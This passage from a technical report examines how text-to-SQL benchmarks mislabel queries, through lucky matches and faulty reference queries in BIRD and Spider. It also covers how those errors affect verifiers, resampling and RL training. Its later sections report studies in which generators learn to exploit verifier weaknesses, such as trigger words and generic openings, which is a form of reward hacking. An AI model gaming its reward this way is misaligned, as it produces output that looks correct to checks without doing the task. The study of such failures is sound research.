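The Orange County question from Alrashed and colleagues falls in the third row. The reference query uses `COUNT(city)` without `DISTINCT`, but the result is the same for that county, so the correct candidate still gets the correct label. The same question about Loudoun County, where cities repeat, would fall in the fourth row, and both labels would be wrong.

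### Lucky matches

A query with a missing condition passes whenever the condition would not change the result on the benchmark's data. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a query that should return only employees with a salary above 50,000 but has no salary filter. It passes if all the relevant employees in the test database earn more than that. The problem is worse when the correct result is empty, because many unrelated queries also return nothing.

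Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how often lucky matches happen on Spider. They ran the queries that 21 systems generated for the dev set on many databases as well as the original one. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries matched the reference on the original database but not on all the others. The rate rose from 3.6% on easy questions to 11.0% on the hardest ones. For a system that passes execution match on 70% of questions, the average rate would make about one pass in eleven a lucky match.

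Zhu and Choi found a much higher rate on BIRD while developing ReViSQL, the training method behind the Thinking Machines model described earlier. They trained Kimi-K2.6 with reinforcement learning and checked the rewarded queries with VeriEQL, which tests whether two queries return the same results on every database up to a fixed size. Over 300 training steps, VeriEQL showed that between 28.8% and 38.4% of the rewarded queries weren't equivalent to the reference, and this share didn't fall as the model improved. In one case, the reference query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the model's query averaged the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained only one item.

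The overall average of 32.8% given earlier probably overstates how many of those queries were wrong. A database can satisfy the schema and still be impossible in practice. Zhong and colleagues describe a table of basketball results that records both the scores and whether team A won. One query could find team A's wins by comparing the scores, and another could use the recorded result. Both answer the question, but they would return different results on an invented database in which team A won a game with the lower score. There are also errors in the other direction, because Zhu and Choi count only the pairs that VeriEQL refutes, and VeriEQL runs out of time on some pairs and doesn't support every SQL feature.

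### Faulty reference queries and ambiguous questions

In KaggleDBQA, the reference query for a question about the number of acres burned in North Carolina in 2006 filters on NY instead of NC, so a correct candidate gets the label No. Alrashed and colleagues found this error and an ambiguous question about the "most popular" state for commodities distribution. "Most popular" could mean the state with the most records or the one with the largest volume of goods, and a candidate based on a different reading from the annotator's will fail.

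Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, looked for such errors in two benchmarks. BIRD Mini-Dev is an official subset of the dev set with 498 distinct questions. Spider 2.0-Snow has larger schemas and much longer queries. Their audit had three steps:

- An agent built on OpenAI's o3 model examined each question, its hint and its reference query. It ran queries of its own on the database and wrote a report on any problems.
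- Two researchers independently checked every example that the agent had flagged, and the whole team of four discussed any disagreements.
- The team looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added the errors that a company called Arcwise had found earlier.

Jin and Zhu found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%). For Spider 2.0-Snow, they could check only the 121 examples with public reference queries, and found errors in 76 (62.8%). The Spider 2.0-Snow figure may be out of date, because Spider 2.0's developers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after Jin and Zhu had copied them.

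They sorted the errors into four types. The counts add up to more than the totals because some examples have several errors.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question's wording | `BETWEEN` includes the end values, but the question excludes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misinterprets the data or schema | A query about schools also includes school districts | 152 | 44 |
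| The domain knowledge is wrong | The hint equates grades 1 to 12 with K-12, which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |

Estimates of BIRD's error rate vary widely because researchers count different things. Arcwise found errors in 32.3% of Mini-Dev. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites another audit that found 6.91% of the reference queries in BIRD dev were wrong. In *ROSE*'s own sample, at least one annotator objected to about 25% of the items. Jin and Zhu's figure is higher partly because they include ambiguous questions and faulty hints.

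### How often an error changes the label

A faulty reference can still produce the right label, so a 52.8% error rate among references doesn't mean that half the labels are wrong. A candidate with a serious mistake of its own will usually fail against both the faulty reference and the corrected one. In the Orange County example, the correct candidate passes against both.

In their second experiment, Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions from BIRD dev and corrected 48 of them. They changed 41 reference queries, 19 questions and 17 hints, and for six questions they added rows to the database so that wrong queries would no longer match. They then ran 16 open-source systems from the BIRD leaderboard on both versions. On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's failures into passes and 8.0 of its passes into failures. About 24 verdicts in 100 therefore changed, which is half the number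 of corrected examples.

Even 24% may overstate the share of wrong labels, because the systems generated new queries for the corrected questions. If the wording of a question changed, a system could write a different query, and both verdicts could be right. The evidence is clearer for questions where only the reference query changed. One system, CHESS, went from failing to passing on 12 of these, and on 11 of the 12 its original query matched the corrected reference. On five of them, the annotators had left `DISTINCT` out of a count, the same mistake as in the customer question.

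The corrections also changed the ranking. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL climbed nine places, while OpenSearch-SQL and GSR each fell nine. The rank correlation between the original and corrected versions was only 0.32, although the ranking on the 100 original questions had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full dev set. The new ranking isn't very reliable either, because each question is worth a percentage point. With only 16 systems, a measured correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The rows added to the database made little difference, since the ranking without them had a correlation of 0.95 with the final one.

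Pei and colleagues compared execution-match labels with human judgement on 585 generated queries for which two SQL experts had independently reached the same verdict. The labels agreed poorly with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. The reported scores imply that about 70% of these queries had failed execution match, far more than usual for the systems that wrote them, so the sample can't give a typical error rate for the labels. But the scores also imply that the experts accepted about 60% of the queries that had failed and rejected almost none of those that had passed.

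That last result seems to conflict with VeriEQL's finding that a third of matches weren't equivalent. The results probably differ because the experts judged whether a query answered the question and tolerated some differences in details such as duplicates, while VeriEQL requires identical results on every database it checks.

### Errors in the training data

Reward models such as GradeSQL-7B learn from BIRD's training split, for which there is less evidence about errors. In 2023, Pourreza and Rafiei detected errors in 18.2% of a subset. Zhu and Choi later had an expert examine each of about 2,500 randomly sampled examples. A second expert checked the corrections, and some examples needed up to four rounds. Zhu and Choi found at least one error in 61.1% of the examples. The reference query was wrong in 52.1%, the question in 26.2% and the hint in 18.2%.

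They also ran the kind of agent that Jin and Zhu had used, and it found only 24.5% of the errors. Jin and Zhu relied on their agent to choose most of the examples for manual review, so they may have missed many errors in Mini-Dev.

When a corrected query returned the same result as the original, Zhu and Choi sent it back for another review. Most of the corrections must therefore change the result on the benchmark's own database. When a correction does change the result, a candidate that the experts would consider right gets the label No, and one that repeats the annotator's mistake gets Yes.

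In GradeSQL's full BIRD training set, 58.63% of the candidates are labelled Yes. If every question supplied the same number of candidates, only about 48% of the candidates would belong to questions with a sound reference query. Even if all of those were labelled Yes, about 11% of all candidates would be labelled Yes because they matched a faulty reference. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be higher or lower, because questions supply different numbers of candidates and the experts reworded some of the questions.

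### The audit of rejected reference queries

Alrashed and colleagues looked for faulty reference queries using synthetic execution, a verifier that tests a query on an invented database. It rejected 1,067 of the 3,815 reference queries in their three benchmarks. They examined 90 of the rejected queries by hand and found problems with 63. In 42 cases the reference query was wrong, in 19 the question was ambiguous, and in two the query returned columns nobody had asked for.

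The sample contains only reference queries that a verifier had already rejected, and it draws equally from two groups of very different sizes, so the 70% found faulty (63 of 90) is not the benchmarks' overall error rate. References were faulty in 43 of the 45 cases where the verifier had accepted the generator's query for the same question, and in 20 of the 45 where it had rejected that query too.

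After adjusting for the size of each group, they estimate that about 674 of the 1,067 rejected references are faulty, with a 99% interval from 359 to 910. That would be about 18% of all reference queries in the three benchmarks. For BIRD alone, the estimate is 349 of 1,534, or 23%. These estimates exclude faulty references that the verifier accepted, so the true rates are probably higher.

The adjusted error rates for synthetic execution given earlier also come from this audit, and they may be too favourable. Alrashed and colleagues looked for wrong labels only where the label disagreed with the verifier. If the verifier accepts a faulty reference query, the label is also Yes, so the mistake still counts as a correct decision.

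### What random label errors would do to AUROC

If label errors were random, their effect on AUROC would be easy to calculate. Suppose that half the candidates are right and half are wrong, and that each label flips with probability *e*, regardless of the question, the candidate or its score. Let *A* be the verifier's true AUROC. The measured AUROC is the probability that a random candidate labelled Yes scores above a random candidate labelled No. There are three cases:

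- Both labels are correct, with probability (1 − *e*)². The candidate labelled Yes scores higher with probability *A*.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability *e*². The candidate labelled Yes is actually the wrong query, so it scores higher with probability 1 − *A*.
- One label is wrong, with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The two candidates are then both right or both wrong, so the probability is 0.5.

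Adding these together gives

measured AUROC = (1 − *e*)²*A* + *e*²(1 − *A*) + *e*(1 − *e*) = 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*)(*A* − 0.5)

With *e* = 0.2, a verifier with a true AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.74, and a perfect verifier scores 0.80. A true gap of 0.10 between two verifiers shrinks to 0.06, but the better one still scores higher.

GradeSQL-7B had a measured AUROC of 0.583 on BIRD dev, where 57% of the candidates were labelled correct. Under the formula, if 20% of the labels had flipped at random, its true AUROC would be about 0.64. That is still low, so random label errors at that rate can't explain its poor performance at accepting and rejecting queries.

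Richardson's best AUROC on BIRD was 0.822, with GPT-4o and Claude combined as judges. If a fraction *e* of the labels is flipped at random, the measured AUROC can't exceed 1 − *e*. So, apart from sampling error, at most about 18% of those labels could be wrong at random. If more are wrong, some of the label errors must coincide with the judges' mistakes.

### Learning the annotators' habits

Real label errors are systematic. All the candidates for a question share one reference query, so one annotator mistake can affect all 32 labels. Lucky matches, where a wrong query happens to return the same result as the reference, only turn No labels into Yes. Most importantly, when the reference is faulty, candidates that contain the same mistake are more likely to be labelled Yes.

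Random errors would do limited harm to training. If each label were flipped with probability *e*, a query that is right with probability *p* would be labeled Yes with probability *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*. With *e* = 0.2 and enough data, a verifier would learn to score a certainly correct query 0.8 and a certainly wrong one 0.2, so it would still rank them in the right order.

Systematic labeling errors can make a verifier rank a wrong query above the correct one. Suppose annotators forgot `DISTINCT` in 60% of the training questions that need it, and the data always contains repeats. The plain count would be labeled Yes 60% of the time and the distinct count only 40%, so a verifier that learned these labels well would rank the plain count first. If the test set's annotators had the same habit, this verifier would appear to be right on 60% of such questions, while one that always chose the distinct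 count would appear to be right on only 40%.

There is direct evidence that generators learn this mistake. Zhu and Choi trained one model on the uncorrected BIRD data, and it used `DISTINCT` correctly on only 5 of the 30 problems that required it. In Jin and Zhu's experiment, the fine-tuned system SFT CodeS-15B lost two passes after the missing `DISTINCT` was added to the annotators' queries, because its own queries had also left it out.

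Pei and colleagues also found that fine-tuned systems tend to follow a benchmark's conventions. Their scoring method, ROSE, uses o3 to judge whether a query answers the question, with the reference query only as evidence against it. On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 scored 55.74% under execution match and 88.93% under ROSE. OmniSQL-32B, whose training data includes BIRD, scored 68.92% and 79.49%, so it ranked above GPT-5 under execution match but below it under ROSE. ROSE, with a kappa of 0.80, agreed with the experts much better than execution match did. However, o3 comes from the same company as GPT-5 and may interpret questions the same way.

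The evidence for verifiers is less direct. Contextual-SQL, the former BIRD leader, chooses among its candidates with a reward model trained on the whole BIRD training split. When Jin and Zhu corrected the 100 questions, it fell from first place to seventh, and 14 of its passes became failures. OpenSearch-SQL, which puts training examples in its prompt, also lost 14 passes, and no other system lost as many. We would expect this if both systems had picked up the annotators' habits. But OmniSQL also trained on BIRD, and its accuracy rose after the corrections. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of Contextual-SQL's reward model from that of its generator.

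Benchmark scores may therefore favour a verifier trained on the same benchmark over a prompted judge with a better understanding of SQL. Wrong labels also make small differences between selection methods hard to interpret. GradeSQL's verifier beat majority voting by 30 questions on BIRD dev. If 24% of verdicts changed there as well, about 370 would change for each method. Many of these changes would be the same for both, but the rest could easily widen the lead or eliminate it.

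### Testing on several databases

Zhong and colleagues developed test suites to prevent lucky matches. For each reference query, their program makes an average of 94 variants that each differ from it in one respect, such as a number, a column name, a comparison sign or a missing phrase. It then generates up to 1,000 databases of random data that fits the schema, including values from the reference query and values close to them. It keeps a database only if that database exposes a variant that the databases already kept do not.

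For the customer question, one variant would be the reference query without `DISTINCT`. The suite must include a database in which some customer ordered twice, so that the variant returns a different count from the reference query.

On Spider, the original databases missed 5% of the variants, while 1,000 random databases missed less than 1%, mostly variants equivalent to the reference. An average of 42 databases per question was enough. Running all the reference queries on the suites took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. Zhong and colleagues also examined 100 queries that passed the suites but failed Spider's stricter official test, which compares the queries' text clause by clause, and found all 100 correct.

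Labelling hundreds of thousands of training candidates this way would take much longer. But when Zhong and colleagues replaced each suite with a single random database, the verdicts for all 21 systems were the same. They still recommend the full suites for evaluation, but suggest the single database for training, where an occasional mistake matters less.

Test suites don't correct faulty reference queries, and can make the labels worse. In the Orange County example, the correct query passes on the original database, but on a database where a city appears twice, it would return a different result from the faulty reference and get the label No.

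### Adding an equivalence check to the reward

Zhu and Choi used VeriEQL to make the rewards in reinforcement learning more accurate. A query whose result matches the reference query's result gets 1, or 0.8 if VeriEQL shows that the two queries aren't equivalent. They keep most of the reward because VeriEQL can fail. They also subtract 0.1 for each violated rule about using the question's hint.

The two changes together raised Kimi-K2.6's accuracy by 2.8 points on one corrected version of BIRD Mini-Dev and 3.8 points on another. These figures don't measure VeriEQL's contribution separately. The check also treats the reference query as correct, so, like a test suite, it works best after someone has corrected the references.

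### Training on verified data

Correcting the data made a larger difference. When Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6 on the original BIRD training split, its scores on the two corrected test sets fell by 7.0 and 5.0 points. Training it on their 2,500 verified examples instead raised its scores by 7.2 and 5.0 points, even though the original split is 3.8 times as large. Qwen3-235B, trained without the changes to the reward, scored 16.1 and 11.0 points higher with the verified data than with the original.

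Some of this gain may come from shared conventions, because the same team helped correct both the training examples and the test sets. A model trained on their decisions about ties or missing values would have an advantage on a test that follows the same rules. But the verified data also raised Qwen3-235B's scores by 11.8 and 14.0 points on two versions of Spider 2.0, which other researchers had annotated.

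All these gains are for generators. A verifier trained on corrected labels should benefit for the same reason, but how much is uncertain. Verified data is expensive, and Cobbe and colleagues' arithmetic verifier didn't help when trained on too few problems. More candidates for the same 2,500 questions would give a verifier more labels, but no new questions or databases.

Removing suspicious examples takes less work than correcting them. In the audit by Alrashed and colleagues, the verifier rejected 358 references while accepting the generator's query for the same question. Deleting those questions would remove an estimated 345 faulty references and about 13 sound ones. Many faulty references would remain, including all those that the verifier accepted.

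## Unseen databases, new generators and heavy selection

A trained verifier learns from particular databases and usually from one generator's mistakes. In use, it may have to score attempts on other databases or from a newer generator, and it may have to pick from a very large number of them. Any of these changes can make its scores less reliable, even if every training label was correct.

### Testing on a database the verifier hasn't seen

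Richardson trained four verifiers on 6,400 queries labelled by execution match. These queries are probably the eight GPT-4o-mini samples for each of the study's 800 BIRD questions, so they cover only eight databases.

In leave-one-database-out testing, a verifier trains on seven of the eight databases and scores queries for the one left out. Each database is left out once, and the result is the average of the eight AUROCs.

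| Verifier | Familiar databases | Unseen databases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on log-probability, agreement and text features | 0.768 | 0.661 |
| ModernBERT, a small text classifier | 0.785 | 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to give a verdict | 0.766 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to give a verdict | 0.798 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o, no training | | 0.710 |

All four trained verifiers did worse than GPT-4o on unseen databases. GPT-4o's lead is only 0.04 to 0.05, and Richardson gives no confidence interval for it, but GPT-4o beat the fine-tuned models on each of the eight databases.

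The drop from the first column to the second probably exaggerates the effect of a new schema. The figures for familiar databases probably pool all the questions, while those for unseen databases are averages over databases. Averaging over databases instead of pooling was enough to lower GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.06. If it lowers the trained verifiers' AUROC as much, the new schema itself lowers it by about 0.05 to 0.08.

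### Attempts to close the gap

Richardson tried four remedies and concludes that none of them closes the gap, though the results are more mixed than that.

Adding 20 Spider databases to the training data raised the 1.5B model's AUROC on unseen databases from 0.659 to 0.682. This closed nearly half the gap to GPT-4o, so more variety seems to help. The enlarged set had only 28 databases, while Spider's full training split has 140. Richardson leaves open whether a much broader collection would work better.

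Increasing the model's size from 1.5B to 7B parameters hardly changed the result on unseen databases (0.662), though it added 0.032 on databases seen in training. The larger model learned more about its training databases without getting better at judging SQL for others.

Adding a strong judge's explanations to the training data lowered a 1.5B model's score from 0.653, with verdicts alone, to 0.564. A model this small may pick up the style of an explanation without being able to do the reasoning, and then base its verdict on a faulty argument. The pairwise judge in *JudgeSQL* also learned from a larger model's explanations, but it had a second training stage with reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't rule out training on explanations.

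The last remedy was to train on one benchmark and test on the other. The small model trained on Spider scored 0.672 on BIRD. When trained on BIRD, it scored 0.713 on Spider, about the same as the 0.712 scored there by GPT-4o, a large model not trained for the task. Richardson compares both scores with GPT-4o's results on BIRD, even though the second is from Spider, and so counts the remedy as a failure.

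### What the trained verifiers may have learned

Richardson suggests that the trained verifiers rely on surface patterns in each schema. A verifier trained on the shop's data might learn that correct queries on `orders` usually contain `DISTINCT`, without learning that the word matters because a customer can order twice. It would then have no basis for judging a query that counts the patients in a clinic's `visits` table.

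The evidence for this is indirect. In Richardson's study, an untrained judge did just as well without the schema, but that doesn't show what the trained verifiers depend on. A more direct test would be to rename the tables and columns of a familiar database and check whether a trained verifier's AUROC falls.

The annotators' habits could also explain part of the drop. Jin and Zhu found the same annotation mistakes in several questions about the same database. A verifier that learned those mistakes would score well on that database without improving on unseen ones.

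Trained verifiers sometimes work on new schemas. BIRD and Spider use different databases for training and testing, so the gains over majority voting that Tritto and colleagues report all come from databases their verifier hadn't seen. Their verifier had trained on many more databases than Richardson's verifiers, and it only had to choose among candidates for the same question. It did much worse when Shukla and colleagues used it to accept or reject single queries on unfamiliar databases.

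### When to train a verifier in-house

A company that always queries the same databases may still do better with its own verifier. On familiar databases, the 7B model scores 0.798, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.770. The simplest of the four verifiers needs no language model calls beyond those that generate the queries. The company can also run a small verifier on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send its schema to an outside provider.

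The 6,400 labels may take less work than their number suggests. One reference query is enough to label every candidate for its question, so 800 reference queries would be enough. A company may already have these in its analysts' past work, though it should check them for mistakes first.

Cost is a stronger reason than accuracy to train a verifier. A company with some labelled questions could instead combine the scores of GPT-4o and Claude, a combination that reached 0.822 in Richardson's study. An in-house verifier also needs new labels whenever the company adds a database. The company can estimate the risk in advance by running the leave-one-out test on its own databases. Until it has labels for a new database, it can use a large untrained judge.

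### Changing the generator

The verifier that Tritto and colleagues trained on OmniSQL-7B's queries also worked with larger OmniSQL generators. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the verifier, a single query and majority voting on BIRD dev.

| Generator | One query | Majority voting | Verifier | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSQL-7B | 63.89 | 66.95 | 68.90 | 80.57 |
| OmniSQL-14B | 64.28 | 67.01 | 69.04 | 80.90 |
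| OmniSQL-32B | 64.02 | 63.95 | 69.30 | 82.20 |

The verifier recovered about 29% of the available gain with each of the larger generators, compared with 30% for the one it had trained on. With the 32B generator, it beat voting by 82 questions, mostly because voting did unusually badly there, no better than taking a single query.

This is a mild test because the three generators belong to one family and have nearly the same accuracy with one query, so they probably make similar mistakes. The paper also tests several model families, but as verifiers, while OmniSQL-7B still writes the candidates. Replacing OmniSQL with a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.1 would be a much bigger change, and these results provide little evidence about it.

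Some evidence from mathematics suggests that verifiers give a stronger generator's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong, so a fixed threshold lets more of its wrong answers through. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 19 reward models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared, with only 9 of the 19 still accepting more of the larger model's wrong answers.

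After a shift like that, a system that accepts or rejects individual queries would need a new threshold. These two generators are also from the same family.

A new threshold can't change how a judge ranks queries, so it isn't enough when the ranking gets worse. This happened with an untrained judge when Richardson switched to a stronger generator. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a reference-free verifier that rejected 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. A company that switches generators should therefore label a sample of the new generator's queries before it trusts the old verifier.

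### Resampling until the verifier accepts

Some systems ask the generator for another query each time the verifier rejects one. Suppose that each new query is right with probability *p*, independently of the earlier ones. Let FRR be the verifier's false rejection rate and FAR its false acceptance rate. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The verifier accepts a right query, with probability *a* = *p*(1 − FRR).
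- The verifier accepts a wrong query, with probability *b* = (1 − *p*)FAR.
- The verifier rejects the query and the system tries again, with probability 1 − *a* − *b*.

The system can return a right query on the first attempt, or on the second after one rejection, and so on. Adding up these chances gives

*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)²*a* + … = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = *p*(1 − FRR) / (*p*(1 − FRR) + (1 − *p*)FAR)

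This limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Iyengar also shows that if the system gives up after *N* attempts, the chance that it returns a right answer is this limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − *a* − *b*)^*N*. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. Further attempts make it more likely that the user gets an answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

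With an FRR of 0.2 and an FAR of 0.4, the limit is 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.75 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.08 / 0.44 ≈ 0.18 when *p* is 0.1. The verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by (1 − FRR)/FAR, which is 2 here, so odds of 3 to 2 become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9. To reach 0.75 when *p* is 0.1, the verifier would need an FAR of about 0.03 with the same FRR.

The same formula gives rough limits for the SQL verifiers in earlier sections:

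| Verifier | FRR | FAR | Limit at *p* = 0.6 | Limit at *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.062 | 0.775 | 64% | 12% |
| Synthetic execution | 0.169 | 0.595 | 68% | 13% |
| All three checks must accept | 0.326 | 0.364 | 74% | 17% |
| GradeSQL-7B, threshold 0.50 | 0.398 | 0.462 | 66% | 13% |

None of them would turn a generator that is usually wrong into one that is usually right. The limits are only approximate because they use each verifier's average error rates, and the actual rates can vary widely between questions. An average FAR of 0.4 could come from a verifier that accepts every wrong query on 40% of questions and none on the rest. On the customer question, a generator might write the plain count 70% of the time and the distinct count 30% of the time. If the verifier always accepts both, resampling gives the right answer 30% of the time. If it always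 rejects the plain count and accepts the distinct count, resampling eventually gives the right answer every time.

Asking more judges doesn't necessarily raise the limit. Iyengar used eight language models as judges on MATH-500. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by 1.84. A majority of nine calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, for a factor of 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes mostly confirmed the mistake. The judges shared fewer mistakes on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where nine calls instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

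### Why late answers are less reliable

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these limits on short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge whether solutions were actually correct. Even with unlimited resampling, some of the weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

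They also found that an accepted program was more likely to be wrong the more attempts it had taken. Each attempt at a task has the same chance of success, so the error rate must rise because of which tasks remain. Suppose half of a system's questions have *p* = 0.6 and half have *p* = 0.1, with the same FRR of 0.2 and FAR of 0.4. About 48% of the answers it accepts on the first attempt are wrong. By the fourth attempt, it has already answered most of the easier questions, and 66% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

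Extra attempts can therefore do harm if wrong answers have serious consequences. When Stroebl and colleagues gave 1 point for a right program and subtracted 4 points for a wrong one that passed the tests, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computation. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number was zero.

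Stroebl and colleagues report a higher false positive rate for weaker models, while Iyengar reports a higher one for stronger models, but they define the rate differently. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass. Iyengar's rate rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. If a hypothetical model were right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs passed, about 3% of its passing programs would be wrong. If another were right only 20% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs passed, about 17% of its passing programs would be wrong.

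### Picking the highest score

Best-of-N has no threshold, but it can still select wrong candidates that the verifier has overrated. A candidate may rank first because it is right or because its score is too high, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a badly overrated candidate. Suppose 2% of wrong queries score higher than any right query could. Among 32 different wrong candidates, the chance that at least one scores that high is 48%.

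Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall as *N* grows. Suppose half of all candidates are right and the verifier gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of candidates | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 60% |
| Medium | 45% | 80% |
| Low | 40% | 12.5% |

The scores are useful overall, but the highest score is less reliable than the middle one, perhaps because the verifier gives its highest score to a common kind of wrong query. Iyengar's formula for top-score selection, with ties broken at random, gives an accuracy of 50% for a single candidate, 69% for Best-of-4, 65% for Best-of-8 and 60% for Best-of-32. With enough candidates, at least one almost always gets the highest score, so accuracy approaches 60%.

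Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this effect systematically. They used one reward model, which they called the gold standard, in place of human judges, and trained other reward models on its labels. They then optimised answers for the trained models' scores and measured how the gold score changed. For Best-of-N, the gold score followed

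*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the answers away from what the generator would normally write. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the trained reward model. The gold score rises until *d* reaches *α*/2*β* and then falls, although the trained model's own score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which a higher score from the trained model means a lower true reward.

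For Best-of-N, the KL divergence is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so its square root, *d*, is 1.1 for 8 candidates, 1.6 for 32 and 2.4 for 1,000. This slow growth may partly explain why GradeSQL's accuracy on BIRD levelled off by 32 candidates without clearly falling. Many of the 32 samples are probably also repeats. Reinforcement learning can optimise against the verifier much more strongly, because it changes the generator itself, which can learn to write whatever the verifier overrates.

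### Training a generator on imperfect rewards

Many developers train generators by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides the reward. A common method has the generator write a group of answers to each question, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a verifier's errors are random, with an FRR of 0.2 and an FAR of 0.4. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0.4. The gap,

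*J* = 1 − FRR − FAR = 0.4

is smaller than a perfect verifier's gap of 1, but it still favours right answers. Over thousands of updates the random errors largely cancel out. In resampling, the system returns an answer on the strength of a single verdict, so nothing cancels.

At a threshold of 0.50, GradeSQL-7B has a *J* of only 0.14, so its verdicts would be a very weak reward signal even if all its errors were random.

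Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much random error in the rewards a model can tolerate during training. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and corrupted some of the test results. When they reversed the results for a whole group of answers 20% of the time, the model's final score stayed within one point of the 0.890 it reached with clean rewards. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be more than one point. When they reversed the results 30% of the time, the score fell by two points.

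Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild error. If **A** lists how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group average, the reversal turns it into −**A**. With a reversal probability of 0.2, the average update is 0.8**A** − 0.2**A** = 0.6**A**, which still points in the right direction. Reversing the results of individual answers can change which answer in the group looks best, and doing this to only 10% of them lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

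Plesner and colleagues redrew these errors each time the model was given a problem, whereas a real verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, the generator's best score was 0.871 with a 30B verifier. With a 4B verifier, the score peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, while the verifier's rewards kept rising. These are single runs, and both verifiers could read the unit tests, which a reference-free verifier can't.

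### Errors a generator can learn to exploit

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow training, but errors the generator can learn to trigger can stop progress or destroy what the model has learned, even if they are rare at first.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests this on simple tasks with a verifier that wrongly accepts certain answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6% when the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% under correct rewards. When the verifier accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that got answers accepted only half the time gave too little advantage for the model to learn it.

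Learned verifiers have such weaknesses without anyone planting them. In one study in the review, a language model judge rewarded generic openings, and 94% of the generator's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of the ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. GradeSQL's reward model might have a similar weakness, because its training data leaves out queries that fail to run. A generator trained only on its scores could learn to write broken queries that look convincing. Giving no reward to queries that fail to run would fix this particular weakness.

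A mistake spreads more easily if the verifier accepts it on many questions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per problem. They kept the false acceptance rate fixed and varied how many problems shared a wrong answer. Final accuracy was 97.4% when each problem had a different wrong answer and 84.0% when all 64 shared one. The second figure is less certain because the runs varied widely and one of the ten collapsed.

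The difference arises because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more likely on others, and withholding the reward makes it less likely. In Li and colleagues' simplified theory, a wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the right one if the share of problems where it earns a reward exceeds the share of the model's answers that currently earn one.

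SQL queries that wrongly leave out `DISTINCT` can still pass on many questions. If they pass on 60% of them, the theory predicts that this mistake will become more common while the generator's pass rate is 50% and less common once the rate is above 60%. A wrong constant that happens to match on one question should be much less dangerous. Even the multiplication model doesn't fully meet the theory's assumptions, so these percentages are only illustrative.

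### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows the two error rates, random errors are easy to correct on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose replacing the verifier's verdict *v*, which is 1 or 0, with

(*v* − FAR) / (1 − FRR − FAR)

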